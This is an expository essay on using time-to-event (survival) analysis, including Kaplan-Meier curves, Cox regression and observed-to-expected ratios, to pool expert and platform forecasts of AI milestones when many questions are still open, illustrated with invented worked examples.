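# Time-to-event models for pooling forecasts of AI milestones when many questions are still open

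## Milestone forecasts, open questions and the basics of time-to-event analysis

Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, is the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen. The first events it studied were deaths. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, traces it to the life table that John Graunt published in London in 1662, and to Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used figures from what is now Wrocław to price an annuity. The same methods now also apply to machine failures, criminal reoffending and cancelled subscriptions. In all these fields, observation usually stops before the event has happened in every case. For example, some patients are still alive when a study ends, and some customers still subscribe.

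Researchers and forecasting platforms have asked people to forecast when AI systems will reach each of hundreds of milestones. A milestone is a named achievement with a stated test for whether, and on what date, an AI system reached it. An analyst studying these forecasts has to stop recording outcomes on some date, called the data cut-off. Many questions will still be open then, meaning that nobody has yet recorded the milestone as reached. Time-to-event models can use these unfinished observations. The best known is the Cox model, a regression that relates the rate at which events happen to the characteristics of each case. No published study appears to have fitted one to forecasts of AI milestones, although the data and the methods both exist.

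### Three forms of milestone forecast

The simplest milestone forecast is the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for such forecasts from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In August and September 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven hard mathematical problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%.

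The resolution criteria for a question like this matter as much as the date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that humans found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. A panel of five mathematicians then judges whether the assistance was substantial. A recent case has already tested this wording. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute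 holds that formal verification alone does not meet its prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

The milestone's date depends on whether an analyst goes by the proof, which puts it in November 2026 at the latest, or waits for Clay's full procedure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland lists Clay's conditions: publication in a qualifying outlet, a delay of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Because of these conditions, Mayland gave the 2027 date only 2%. On this strict reading, the question is still open in December 2026, and its 2027 part will resolve "no" even though the proof exists. The looser reading is also defensible, because LEAP's wording requires credible reports by Clay and does not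 mention the award of a prize. The two readings place the event about two years or more apart.

A forecaster can also give a full distribution over dates. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting platform, is an example. It opened on 23 August 2020 and can stay open until the end of 2199. In early 2025, the combined forecast of about 1,500 people had quartiles at October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038, with 1.7% of the probability beyond the last date forecasters could choose. By December 2026, about 1,900 people had taken part and Metaculus showed an estimate of 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in early 2025. The question was still unresolved, although the earlier lower quartile had passed.

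In the remaining form, the reverse of the fixed-date question, the survey fixes a probability and the respondent supplies the year. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median answer for a 50% probability was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the general public.

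Stated years can carry a condition that is easy to lose. In the same survey the median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Supposing that it does happen, the experts' median years were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Without the supposition, 2050 is no longer the even-odds year. Multiplying through gives roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come somewhere between the two. (The sum is rough, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.)

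### Why an open question is neither a "no" nor a missing value

Suppose a question about whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2040 is still open when the data are cut off in December 2026. An analyst who codes it as "no" assumes that the milestone will not arrive in the next fourteen years, while one who deletes it discards the fact that the milestone had not arrived by December 2026. That fact is evidence about how long such milestones take, and it is stronger evidence the longer the question has been open.

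Deleting open questions also biases the dataset towards easy milestones, because hard ones tend to be the ones still open. Chen illustrates the problem with coma patients who have not yet woken. Dropping them is unwise because they may have features, such as highly abnormal brain activity, that make waking less likely.

If a milestone has not happened by the end of 2027, the answer to "Will it happen by the end of 2027?" is "no", and the analyst can score a forecaster's probability for that date. The time-to-event observation is still incomplete, because the analyst knows only that the time to the milestone is longer than the time from the question's opening to the deadline. That lower limit keeps rising if observation continues and the milestone still has not happened.

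### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the time from a chosen starting point until an AI system reaches the milestone. The survival function is the probability that this has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival curve starts at 1 and never rises. The term "survival" comes from the study of deaths, and here it means only that the milestone is still ahead. All three forms of forecast describe this curve. A probability p that the milestone will be reached by a fixed date gives one point on the curve, 1 − p. A distribution over dates gives the whole curve. A forecast of the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached gives the date at which the curve falls to one half.

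The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero

This equals f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of T. As Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, point out, the hazard is a rate and not a probability. It can exceed 1, and it can rise or fall over time. Adding it up from zero to t gives the cumulative hazard:

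H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du = −ln S(t), so that S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The LEAP medians show how the conversion works. Probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 mean survival of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms of these survival values are the cumulative hazards, 0.105, 0.223 and 0.916. The cumulative hazard grows by 0.118 between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, or about 0.04 a year, and by 0.693 over the following decade, or about 0.07 a year. If the medians are treated as one curve, the yearly rate rises by roughly three quarters after 2030. This curve is only an illustration, because each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers and the curve may not match any one expert's forecasts.

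Right-censoring means knowing only that the event had not happened by a certain time. Write C for the time at which observation of a question stops. The analyst sees

Y = min(T, C), and δ = 1 if T ≤ C, otherwise δ = 0

An open question is recorded as a pair such as Y = 4 years, δ = 0. This is the most common case for milestone forecasts. Other observations are interval-censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the event fell between two dates. METR's measurements are an example. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks on which any measured model succeeded 80% of the time took a human 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three-hour result has an exact publication date, but some system first had that ability at an unknown time between the last model that fell short and 8 May. Wang and colleagues also define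 left-censoring, where the event happened an unknown length of time before the recorded time.

Delayed entry, or left truncation, concerns which milestones get into the data at all. A milestone enters only if nobody had reached it when someone wrote the question. LEAP's background text listed six unsolved prize problems and left the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture, to one side, because Grigori Perelman had solved it in 2002. Suppose an analyst treats the six as cases and starts the clock in 2000, when Clay chose the problems. Each then enters at age 25, and its first 25 years cannot count as time under observation, since a problem solved in those years would not be on the list. If v is the age at entry, the relevant probability for t > v is

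P(T > t | T > v) = S(t) / S(v)

Whether this correction is needed depends on where the clock starts, which Chen calls the time of origin and insists on defining precisely. Mayland objected on similar grounds to a base rate of one prize problem in 25 years, because the Navier–Stokes equation goes back to 1822 and the P versus NP problem to 1971. Counting from the day each question opened makes the correction unnecessary, because every question then enters at time zero. The results then apply only to milestones that had not been reached when their questions opened.

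The last definition is the risk set, the questions still open and under observation just before time t. With entry time vᵢ and observed time Yᵢ for question i,

R(t) = { i : vᵢ < t ≤ Yᵢ }

*Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk set in the same way for patients, as those who, just before t, have neither had the event nor been censored. Only members of the risk set could have the event at t, so they form the denominator of the estimated rate.

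### Five invented questions and their Kaplan-Meier curve

In this invented example, five questions about different AI milestones open on the same day. For each question, the forecasters give a median time to the event, and the analyst stops recording after 4 years.

| Forecast median | Outcome at the 4-year cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Reached after 2 years |
| 2 years | Reached after 1.5 years |
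| 4 years | Open |
| 8 years | Reached after 3 years |
| 16 years | Open |

How long do milestones like these take? In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the estimator that most analysts still use for such data. It breaks survival up into steps, one for each time at which an event occurs. If r questions are in the risk set just before an event time and d of them have the event, the estimated chance of getting past that time is (r − d)/r. The survival estimate is the product of these fractions up to t:

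Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/rⱼ), over all event times tⱼ ≤ t

| Event time | Risk set | Reached | Chance of getting past | Ŝ just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |

The curve stays at 0.4 from year 3 to year 4, where the data end. The five outcomes don't show what it does after that. The median time is 3 years, the first point at which the curve is at or below one half.

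Dropping the two open questions leaves times of 1.5, 2 and 3 years, whose median is 2 years, a year shorter than with all five. The curve for these three alone falls to zero at year 3, as if every milestone of this kind arrived within three years, even though two of the five had not arrived after four.

In this example Ŝ is the share of the five questions still open, because both open questions outlast the final event. The two can differ when a question drops out earlier. Suppose the platform had withdrawn the question with the 4-year median after 2.5 years. It would still count in the risk sets at 1.5 and 2 years but not at 3 years, when only two questions would remain. The last fraction would then be 1/2, and the curve would fall to 0.3 instead of 0.4. This calculation is fair only under independent censoring, which here means that the withdrawn question had the same later prospects as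 those that stayed.

A model with a constant hazard λ also shows how open questions affect the estimate. In Chen's likelihood for right-censored data, a resolved question contributes f(Y), the density at its event time, and an open one contributes S(Y), the probability of lasting at least that long. For the five questions, the log-likelihood is 3 ln λ − 14.5λ, where 14.5 is the total number of years under observation (1.5 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4). It is highest at λ = 3/14.5, or 0.21 events per year, which implies a median of about 3.4 years. Deleting the open questions removes 8 years of observation but no events, so the rate rises to 3/6.5, or 0.46 per year, and the median falls to 1.5 years. Another easy mistake is to treat the cut-off as the event date for the two open questions, which gives a median of 2.0 years.

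With only five questions, the estimate is imprecise. The usual standard error for the Kaplan-Meier estimate at year 3 is 0.22, more than half the estimate itself, and even that calculation assumes the milestones arrive independently of one another. The curve also does not use the forecasts. The question with the 8-year median resolved while the one with the 4-year median stayed open, and the estimate would be the same if the two forecasts were swapped.

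### Three things called pooling

People who work with forecasts use the word "pooling" for at least three operations, and mixing them up leads to odd comparisons.

The Kaplan-Meier curve pools outcomes across questions. Each question is one case, with either an event time or a censoring time. The curve estimates how long milestones of a certain kind take to arrive, and the estimate improves as more milestones arrive or stay open for longer.

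Combining several forecasters' answers to one question gives the group's view of that event but no estimate for other milestones. Metaculus, for example, merges about 1,900 forecasts into one date for general AI. The method of combination affects how much of the forecasters' disagreement is visible in the result. LEAP's median of 20% for a prize problem by 2030 does not show that the middle half of the experts ranged from 10% to 50%. For some numerical questions, such as AI's share of electricity use, LEAP also fits a distribution to each forecaster's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and pools samples from all the fitted distributions. The pooled distribution reflects both each forecaster's uncertainty and the differences between forecasters.

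Pooling stated years across survey respondents means taking the median of one year from each person. The median expert year of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks is an example. This median represents the typical answer and may differ from the date at which the group's averaged probability reaches one half. A larger sample would estimate the median more precisely, but it would not add any observed milestones.

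The invented set shows how easy it is to confuse the operations. The five forecast medians (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years) have a median of 4 years, while the Kaplan-Meier median is 3 years. The 4 is the middle of five predictions about different milestones, and the 3 is an estimate from what happened to the whole set, so the difference doesn't show that the forecasts were a year too long. A fair comparison has to compare what has happened on each question, including the open ones, with the forecast for that question.

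An analyst can also enter the years that respondents name into the software as though they were event times. A respondent who gives a milestone less than a 50% chance of happening before 2100 has no median year before then, so the analyst can enter the answer as right-censored at 2100. The resulting curve looks just like the one for the five questions, but its steps mark the years that respondents named, so it would have the same shape even if no AI system had ever reached a milestone.

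## How a Cox-type model would pool the questions

A Cox model is a regression that can compare forecasts with outcomes question by question, including questions that are still open. It treats each question as a medical study treats a patient. The event is the arrival of the milestone, and an open question is a right-censored case. The forecast is a covariate, a characteristic that may explain why some cases have the event sooner than others. The simplest version uses the forecast made on the day the question opened and ignores later updates.

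A Cox-type model can be applied to subjects other than people or machines. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, took machine learning papers as the subjects and an independent reproduction of a paper's claims as the event. One person had tried to reproduce 255 papers and had succeeded with 162. Raff could determine the time taken for 90 of the successes, and treated the failures as right-censored. Nobody had recorded the time spent on the failures, so Raff assigned each one the average time for the successes, 218.8 days. Censoring times are easier to determine for milestone forecasts, because platforms record when each question opened and the analyst chooses the cut-off.

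### The model and its partial likelihood

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, wrote the hazard as a product. For question i with covariate xᵢ,

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βxᵢ)

All questions share a baseline hazard h₀(t), which can have any shape. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the forecast median in years, so that medians of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If β is the coefficient on x, each doubling of the median multiplies the hazard by e^β, the hazard ratio.

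A hazard ratio of 1 per doubling of the forecast median would mean that the forecasts carry no information about which milestones come first. The ratio that accurate forecasts would produce depends on the shape of the forecast distributions. If the hazard is constant, a median of m years implies a hazard of (ln 2)/m, so doubling the median halves the hazard and gives a ratio of 0.5. In a Weibull distribution, whose cumulative hazard grows in proportion to time to the power k, the ratio is 2^−k, or 0.25 when k is 2.

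The model also requires the ratio between two questions' hazards to stay the same over time. Chen points out that every survival curve must therefore be a power of one baseline curve, so no two curves can cross. Forecasts can easily break this rule. Suppose forecasters expect one milestone close to 2030 and are unsure about another by decades in either direction. The second is more likely to arrive in the next year, but the first is more likely to arrive in 2030, so a constant ratio cannot fit both. Cox checked this assumption by adding a term that lets the ratio change over time and seeing whether the fit improved. Raff tested each of the 34 coefficients in the paper-reproduction model separately at the 5% level, and two failed, about as many as expected by chance.

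To estimate β, Cox looked only at the moments when events happen. Suppose one milestone arrives at time t. Given that exactly one question in the risk set R(t) has its event then, the probability that it is question i is

h₀(t) exp(βxᵢ) / Σ h₀(t) exp(βxₗ) = exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxₗ), summing over l in R(t)

The unknown baseline appears in every term and cancels. Periods without events contribute nothing to the estimate of β, because the baseline hazard could have been zero in them. Multiplying these fractions over all the events gives the partial likelihood. Reid explains in *On Partial Likelihood* that the product is not an ordinary conditional probability, since the risk sets overlap, but it behaves like a likelihood in large samples.

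For the five invented questions, write r for e^β. The three events give three factors.

| Event time | x of the milestone reached | x values in the risk set | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | r / (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴) |
| 2 years | 0 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1 / (1 + r² + r³ + r⁴) |
| 3 years | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | r³ / (r² + r³ + r⁴) |

The product is largest at r = 0.47, or β = −0.755. At that value, the expected x values for the three risk sets under the model (0.77 + 0.69 + 2.54) add up to 4, as do the x values of the three milestones reached (1 + 0 + 3). Each doubling of the forecast goes with an estimated 0.47 times the hazard, close to the 0.5 that accurate constant-hazard forecasts would give.

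The two open questions appear only in the denominators, and are in every one. Their forecasts were 4 and 16 years, and each time another milestone arrived first, that mostly supported the forecasts. Without these two questions, the estimated ratio would be 0.54, which indicates a weaker relation between forecasts and arrival times.

### What three events can show

The standard error of β is 0.58, so the usual 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.15 to 1.46. A ratio of 0.15 would mean that the forecasts separate fast and slow milestones very sharply, and 1.46 would mean that they rank them slightly backwards. Cox also used another interval, containing all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it runs from 0.10 to 1.23. Both intervals rely on large-sample theory, and their disagreement suggests that three events are too few for it.

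The probability of a result this good arising by luck can be counted exactly, without relying on the theory. If forecasts had no relation to arrival, any three of the five milestones could have come first in any order, giving 60 equally likely sequences. Judged by Cox's test statistic for β = 0, eight of the 60 match the forecasts at least as well as the observed sequence does, so the probability is about 13%. If the milestones with forecasts of 1, 2 and 4 years had arrived first and in that order, the estimate of β would have been minus infinity, because making β more negative would always improve the fit. Even that perfect sequence would have a 1 in 60 chance of occurring by luck.

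More open questions would do little to improve this, because the precision comes mainly from events. Cox's worked example had 30 relapses among 42 leukaemia patients, half of them on a drug and half in a control group. The estimated hazard in the control group was 5.21 times that in the drug group, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 13.5, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. If each milestone event carried as much information as each of the three here, an analyst would need about 16 independent events for an 80% chance of telling a true ratio of 0.5 from 1. A set with 300 open questions and three events would still be a small dataset for this purpose.

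### Why the coefficient misses a shared error

If the forecasters had doubled all five medians, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, the estimate would still be −0.755. Every x would go up by one, which would multiply the numerator and denominator of every term in the table by the same factor r. The estimate would also stay the same if every milestone arrived in half the time, with events at 0.75, 1 and 1.5 years and the cut-off moved to 2 years, because the order would not change. With the cut-off left at 4 years, the analyst might see more events and get a more precise estimate of the same β. Cox noted that the method uses only the ranks of the times, unless the covariates change with time.

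A Cox model tests whether forecasters rank milestones well. If they all think AI is moving at half its true speed, the coefficient will not show it.

Any error the forecasts share about the pace ends up in the baseline. Once β is known, Norman Breslow's estimator raises the baseline cumulative hazard at each event by one divided by the sum of exp(βx) over the risk set. In the example the steps are 0.54, 0.73 and 2.68. They imply that a question with a 1-year forecast had a 2% chance of still being open at year 4, one with a 4-year forecast 42%, and one with a 16-year forecast 82%. These curves fit what happened, however wrong the forecasts were about the pace. The cumulative hazards that the fitted model assigns to the five questions add up to exactly 3, the number of events, and the total would match the number of events in any dataset. So checking the fitted model against its own data can't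 reveal a shared error, and the analyst has to go back to the original forecasts.

### Stretching the forecast times

An accelerated failure time model keeps the forecast's time scale. In its simplest form for milestones,

Tᵢ = θ · mᵢ · Wᵢ

where mᵢ is the forecast median and Wᵢ is a random factor with a median of 1 and the same distribution for every question. The shared error is θ. If θ is 2, milestones typically take twice as long as forecast, and if it is 0.5, half as long. When W has an exponential distribution, the best estimate of θ is ln 2 times the sum of Yᵢ/mᵢ over all questions, open ones included, divided by the number of events. For the five questions this is 3.03/3 = 1.01, so the forecasts were about right on average.

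Replacing mᵢ with a power of mᵢ adds a second parameter, which can also measure ranking and lets long forecasts be wrong by a different factor from short ones. Fitted to the same data with an exponential W, this version gives a true median of about 1.2 years for a 1-year forecast and 11 years for a 16-year forecast. Each doubling of the forecast multiplies the true median by 1.75 (95% interval 0.74 to 4.1). With only three events, this estimate is as uncertain as the Cox coefficient.

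Cox described physical processes that would lead to each model. If damage accumulates until it passes a fixed tolerance, and stress only changes how quickly it accumulates, then stress rescales time and the accelerated model is right. If ageing continues regardless of stress, and the chance of failure at any moment is an ageing term multiplied by a stress term, the hazards are proportional. By analogy, the accelerated model better fits a milestone that needs a certain accumulated amount of research, and the proportional hazards model better fits one that depends on a single idea. Event times will rarely show which model is right. The two are identical under a Weibull distribution, and Cox warned more generally against inferring a mechanism from failure times alone.

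### The observed-to-expected ratio

The accelerated model still needs a common distribution for W. The observed-to-expected ratio does without one, because each question brings its own forecast curve.

Let H be the cumulative hazard that a forecast implies. If the forecast is correct, H(T), the cumulative hazard at the moment the milestone arrives, has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the shape of the forecast. The proof takes one line:

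P(H(T) > u) = P(T > H⁻¹(u)) = exp(−H(H⁻¹(u))) = exp(−u)

If observation stops at a cut-off C, the cumulative hazard up to min(T, C) has mean 1 − exp(−H(C)), which is the forecast probability of an event by C. Each question can have at most one event, so the expected hazard accumulated while it is under observation equals its expected number of events. The lecture notes *Survival Theory Course* give the general result that the count of events minus the hazard accumulated by those at risk is a martingale, a process whose expected future change is always zero. The analyst can add up the hazards over all the questions and compare the sum, E, with the number of milestones reached, O.

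With a constant hazard the cumulative hazard is ln 2 times the years under observation divided by the forecast median.

| Forecast median | Years under observation | Implied cumulative hazard | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.386 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0.520 | 1 |
| 4 years | 4 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 8 years | 3 | 0.260 | 1 |
| 16 years | 4 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 3.03 | 3 |

The ratio is 3/3.03 = 0.99. A ratio above 1 would mean that milestones came faster than the forecasts implied, and a ratio below 1 that they came more slowly. The first question correctly contributes more than one expected event, because its milestone came a year after the forecast median and late arrivals have to balance early ones. If the analyst leaves out the two open questions, the expected total falls to 2.17 while the count stays at 3, so the ratio rises to 1.38. The omission alone makes milestones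 appear to come more than a third faster than the forecasts implied. This is a small example of the bias that Lehmann (2025) describes in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*.

Epidemiologists have worked out how to use this ratio for medical risk models. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, applied it to a cohort of 132,139 women in Washington State. They recommend summing hazards, and warn against adding up each person's predicted probability of the event by the time observation of that person stopped. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary 200-year study of deaths among babies. Everyone dies, but each person's predicted probability of death by the age at which they died is less than one, so even a perfect model would seem to predict too few deaths. The same mistake with the five milestones gives an expected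 count of 2.04 and a ratio of 1.47. An analyst can validly add up the probabilities of an event within the full four years, because the plan was to watch every question that long. This gives 2.64 expected events and a ratio of 1.14. The two methods use the timing of events differently, and the gap between 1.14 and 0.99 is due to chance.

Brentnall and Cuzick treat O as a Poisson count and E as fixed. The exact 95% limits for a count of 3 are 0.62 and 8.77, which puts the ratio between 0.20 and 2.89. Three events are compatible with milestones arriving at anywhere from a fifth of the forecast rate to nearly three times that rate. The interval is approximate because the Poisson assumption suits rare events, and five questions cannot produce 8.77 events. In larger datasets, splitting the observation time into periods short enough that an event is unlikely in each one reduces this problem.

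The same framework can be written as a regression in which the expected count for question i is θ times Eᵢ to the power γ. With γ fixed at 1, θ measures the shared error. Estimating γ shows whether questions with higher forecast risk had proportionately more events. Another check is to split the follow-up by time. In the example, two milestones arrived in the first two years against 2.51 expected, and one arrived in the next two years against 0.52 expected. The ratios are 0.80 and 1.92, and these opposite deviations nearly cancel in the overall ratio of 0.99, although with so few events both could be luck. Errors can also cancel across milestones. Forecasters of 2025 AI progress overshot on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. The best score was 72% when they made their forecasts, and many expected close to 90%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.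 If the same forecasters expected other milestones too late, the pooled ratio could be near 1 even though both kinds of forecast were wrong.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it derives a whole curve from a median. A median fixes one point on the curve, and the assumption of a constant hazard determined the rest. If the forecasters had instead meant a hazard that rises in proportion to time (a Weibull distribution with k = 2), the same five medians and the same outcomes would give an expected count of 4.00 and a ratio of 0.75. Forecasts at several dates leave less to assume. The LEAP experts' medians for a Millennium Prize Problem, read as one curve, add 0.105 expected events if the question is open at the end of 2027, and that number doesn't depend on any assumption about the curve's shape. Lehmann advises forecasters to go further and collect "density forecasts across time",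 a probability for each year, from which the analyst can read the expected count at any cut-off.

### Calendar time or question age

All five invented questions opened on the same day, but questions on real platforms open over many years, so the analyst has to choose what t means. On a calendar clock, t is the date, and a question joins the risk set on the day it opens. On a question-age clock, t is the time since the question opened. The two clocks produce different risk sets, so they can give different Cox coefficients.

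With a calendar clock, each time a milestone is reached, the model compares its question with the others open on that date. Anything that speeds up or slows down all of AI at once, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, affects the whole risk set and cancels along with the baseline. This helps when the aim is to find out how well forecasts rank milestones. However, a calendar clock makes it harder to choose the covariate. A question from 2020 with an 8-year median and one from 2025 with a 3-year median both have a median date of 2028, yet the model gives them different hazards if x is the length of the original forecast. That is right for forecasts with a constant hazard, where the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the question has been open. For forecasts that peak around a date, the time left until the median is the better covariate, and it changes over time.

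The calendar baseline stops at the data cut-off. In Chen's account of the Breslow estimator, the estimated hazard is zero after the last event, but this is a convention, not a prediction that progress will end. The Cox model has no information about the hazard after the cut-off, so to give a probability for 2030 from data that stop in December 2026, the analyst must add an assumption about the hazard from 2027 to 2030.

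A question-age clock appears to avoid this. If some questions opened in 2020, the baseline can cover ages up to six years, enough to forecast until 2032 for a question that opens in December 2026. But this assumes that the baseline hazard in a question's third year is the same whether that year falls in 2023 or 2029. Suppose the yearly hazard was 0.1 in 2021–22, 0.2 in 2023–24 and 0.4 in 2025–26, and that it doubles again to 0.8 in 2027–28. One batch of questions opened at the start of 2021 and another at the start of 2025, with equal total time under observation in their first two years. A model using the age clock would average 0.1 and 0.4 to get a hazard of 0.25 a year for a question opening at the start of 2027. That implies a 39% chance of the event within two years, compared with a true chance of 80%.

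Baselines can fail to carry over in medicine too. *Cross-Platform External Validation of a Locked 12-Gene Prognostic Panel in Lung Adenocarcinoma* applied a fixed Cox model to new groups of patients. In two groups, the observed three-year risk almost exactly matched the prediction, with ratios of 1.02 and 1.00. In a third group, of patients with early-stage disease, the baseline hazard was lower, and the model predicted an average risk of 33.4% when the observed risk was 9.1%. The baseline hazard for new AI milestones could likewise be higher or lower than for old ones.

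A combined analysis can use both clocks, calendar date and question age. *Methods for stratification of person-time and events* does this for disease rates by age and calendar year. It divides the observation time into cells, assumes a constant hazard within each cell, and fits a Poisson regression to the event counts with the time at risk as an offset. For AI milestones, a cell might hold all the time that questions in their second year spent open during 2025. The analyst could then estimate how much of the change in the hazard is associated with the date and how much with the question's age. Separating these from a trend in the kinds of questions people write is harder, because the opening date is the calendar date minus the age. The effect of future calendar years remains unknown, however many cells the analyst uses.

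### Updated forecasts and several forecasters

Forecasters revise their forecasts while a question is open, and the Cox model can use these revisions as a time-varying covariate. At each event, the partial likelihood uses the latest forecast made before that moment for every question in the risk set. The history of each question becomes a series of intervals, each with its own value of x. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) arranges patient registry data in this way, with independent sitting, standing and walking as the milestones and age as the time scale. It excludes milestones that a patient had already reached at an unrecorded age before observation began.

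Using revised forecasts changes what the model measures. A forecaster who cuts a median from three years to two weeks after a laboratory announces a result will rank that milestone correctly, and the hazard ratio will look impressive. This is evidence that the forecaster follows the news, but much weaker evidence about forecasts made years ahead. An analyst interested in long-range skill can use the opening forecast or the one that stood a year before each event.

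Expected counts can also incorporate the revisions. Suppose that two years after opening, forecasters revised the median for their 4-year question to one more year. With constant hazards, the question's last two years under observation contribute 1.39 expected events instead of the original 0.35. The total rises from 3.03 to 4.07, and the ratio drops to 0.74. The original forecasts were about right on average, and the revision was too optimistic.

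More forecasts of the same question do not add events. If 100 forecasters all gave the five medians in the example, an analyst who entered every forecaster-question pair as a separate case would have 500 rows and 300 apparent events. With the simplest treatment of ties, the estimate would stay at 0.47 but its interval would shrink to between 0.42 and 0.53, although the data would contain no new information about AI milestones. It is safer to use one row per question, with the median forecast as x and perhaps the spread between forecasters as a second covariate. To compare individuals, the analyst can fit the model separately to each person's forecasts on the same questions, but the results will all depend on the same few events.

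### Milestones that move together

The standard errors so far assume that milestones are independent. Cox's condition for two event times to be independent is that the hazard of each does not depend on whether or when the other has happened. AI milestones often fail this condition. A model that can complete an eight-hour software task has probably also passed several coding tests, and one release can reach several milestones on the same day. A version of Cox's method handles such ties by comparing the set of milestones reached with every other set of the same size from the risk set. This corrects the calculation for ties, but it still treats the tied events as separate pieces of evidence.

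One way to represent the dependence is with a frailty term, a random factor that multiplies the hazards of all the questions in a group. Software questions might share one factor and robotics questions another. If robotics turns out to be slower than everyone thought, the robotics factor is below 1. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the ordinary estimate of β and widen its standard error by treating each group as one unit, using the "sandwich" formula that Reid describes for likelihoods built from dependent pieces. Such clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups, and a set of AI milestones may have only five or six that are plausibly separate.

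For the observed-to-expected ratio, a factor common to all of AI is more damaging. Let this factor have mean 1 and variance v, and let events be rare enough for the Poisson approximation. The relative variance of the ratio is then about

1/E + v

and its inverse can serve as an effective number of events. Take v = 0.25, so that the general pace of AI could easily be 50% faster or slower than expected. Thirty expected events are then worth 3.5 independent ones, and 300 are worth 3.9. The number can never exceed 4. One period of history supplies one draw of the common factor, and more milestones from the same period do not add a second. A well-calibrated group of forecasters could thus see a ratio of 1.5 across hundreds of questions because they lived through a fast decade. If the factor instead belonged to six separate fields, each with a sixth of the expected events, 30 expected events would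 be worth about 13.

The first of these problems does not affect the Cox coefficient on a calendar clock, because a factor common to every question cancels within each risk set, though factors specific to a single field do not. The partial likelihood can therefore estimate the ranking of questions fairly precisely even when the dataset contains very little information about the overall pace. Where milestones are scores on the same benchmark, threshold-crossing models handle the dependence more directly by modelling the score itself.

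### Do unrelated forecasts form a population?

Lehmann objects to the analogy with survival analysis itself. Survival studies look at a population of humans, machine parts or flowers, but a set of forecasts can refer to completely different events, and then "there is no population". Lehmann tested the argument on Metaculus, which has had questions on the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul and on the legal status of the gray wolf. It is hard to say what a shared rate of occurrence would mean for these two questions.

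A Kaplan-Meier curve for mixed questions is open to a strong objection, because a different list of questions would have given a different curve. The objection is weaker against the Cox model but still applies, because all questions share a baseline hazard. The model therefore requires that the hazards for a proof of a famous conjecture and for a household robot differ only by a constant factor once the forecasts are taken into account. AI milestones have more in common than unrelated events do, since the same models, chips and researchers drive many of them. These shared causes make a common baseline more believable, but they also make the events less independent.

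The observed-to-expected ratio provides a good answer to Lehmann because it compares each question with its own forecast and needs no common baseline. H(T) has the same exponential distribution for every correctly forecast event, whether it concerns a wolf's legal status or a theorem. The central result is that O − E averages zero if each forecast is correct and the cut-off date is fixed in advance, however strongly the milestones depend on one another. Independence does matter for the width of the interval, but the Poisson interval works best for unrelated events, so Lehmann's view of the events as unrelated would help here. Lehmann also accepts that forecasts of a full distribution over time remove the bias, and the ratio is easiest to calculate from such forecasts.

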